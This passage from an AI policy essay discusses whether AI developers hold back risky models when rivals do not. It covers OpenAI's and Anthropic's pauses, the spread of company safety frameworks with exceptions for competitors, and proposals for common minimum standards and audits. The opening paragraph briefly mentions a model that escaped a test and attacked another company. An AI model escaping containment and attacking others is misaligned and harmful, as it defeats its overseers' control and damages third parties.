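This is evidence against the idea that no developer will hold back unless the others do, but how strong it is is less clear, because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to hold back. A model that escapes from a test and attacks another company exposes its developer to lawsuits and embarrassment, whereas refusing a criminal's request mostly benefits strangers. OpenAI's framework also required it to have adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model, so ignoring the danger would have broken a published promise.

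The pause was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold. By 26 October it was publishing additions to Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. A two-week pause is much shorter than a copying lag of several months, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a developer that stopped for a year.

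OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it protects models, from training to release. The April 2025 clause about rivals still seems to be in force.

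On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had argued that stopping while rivals continued could make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible because a company can pause releases while it continues to develop models, and so keep most of its research lead. But its customers can buy a rival's newer model in the meantime. A few days after the announcement, it was too early to tell how many would.

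### How safety frameworks spread

Many other developers have written safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with frameworks by October 2025, also including xAI, Nvidia, the Korean company Naver and the Shanghai AI Lab. If restrictions mainly drove business to careless rivals, we might expect other developers to advertise that they had no framework.

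Anthropic's example was only one reason other developers published safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. Companies may also have wanted to influence future regulation, or to avoid looking worse than their competitors. A leakage model based only on lost customers omits these reasons for stricter rules to spread.

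Publishing a framework is easy and doesn't prove that a developer refuses anything. As developers adopted precautions, they also adopted exceptions for what rivals do. Anthropic widened its clause about rivals in October 2024. Within six months, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were all taking competitors' models or other available tools into account in their own policies. The idea is obvious, so they may have arrived at it separately. But frameworks with an exception for careless rivals are weaker evidence of a race to the top than a count of frameworks suggests.

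The list also omits DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. Leakage is most likely to go to these developers, because their open-weight models are among the main alternatives for people American developers have refused.

### Common minimum rules

When shoppers cross a border to avoid a tax, neighbouring governments can remove the incentive by adopting the same tax. The AI equivalent is a minimum safety standard for every developer. Such a standard would also remove much of the reason for clauses about rivals, because no covered rival could go below the minimum.

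Some common rules already exist. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code of practice. But SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It doesn't stop one developer from choosing weaker safeguards than another, so users can still find a more permissive developer that obeys the law.

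Lehane, writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies judge whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety, and that countries use similar standards of evidence. A company may favour such rules partly out of self-interest, because they would burden its competitors too, but an equal burden also keeps users from moving to a less careful company.

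The United States has a voluntary version, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

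If auditors were allowed to examine a company's safeguards and publish their findings, its competitors would no longer have to guess how careful it is. Anthropic could then more easily tell whether the condition for its promise to match other developers has been met. But teams, audits and internal controls don't determine which requests a model must refuse, so two companies could pass the same audit and still respond differently to the same question about malware.

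The six companies include no Chinese developer, so an attacker whom all six refuse can download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Also missing are Microsoft, Amazon and the small companies that run companion chatbots and image generators on other people's models. The agreement also could not control what people do with weights they have already downloaded, including those that Meta and Nvidia have published. The six do cover most of the likely choices for a business that only wants another closed American model.
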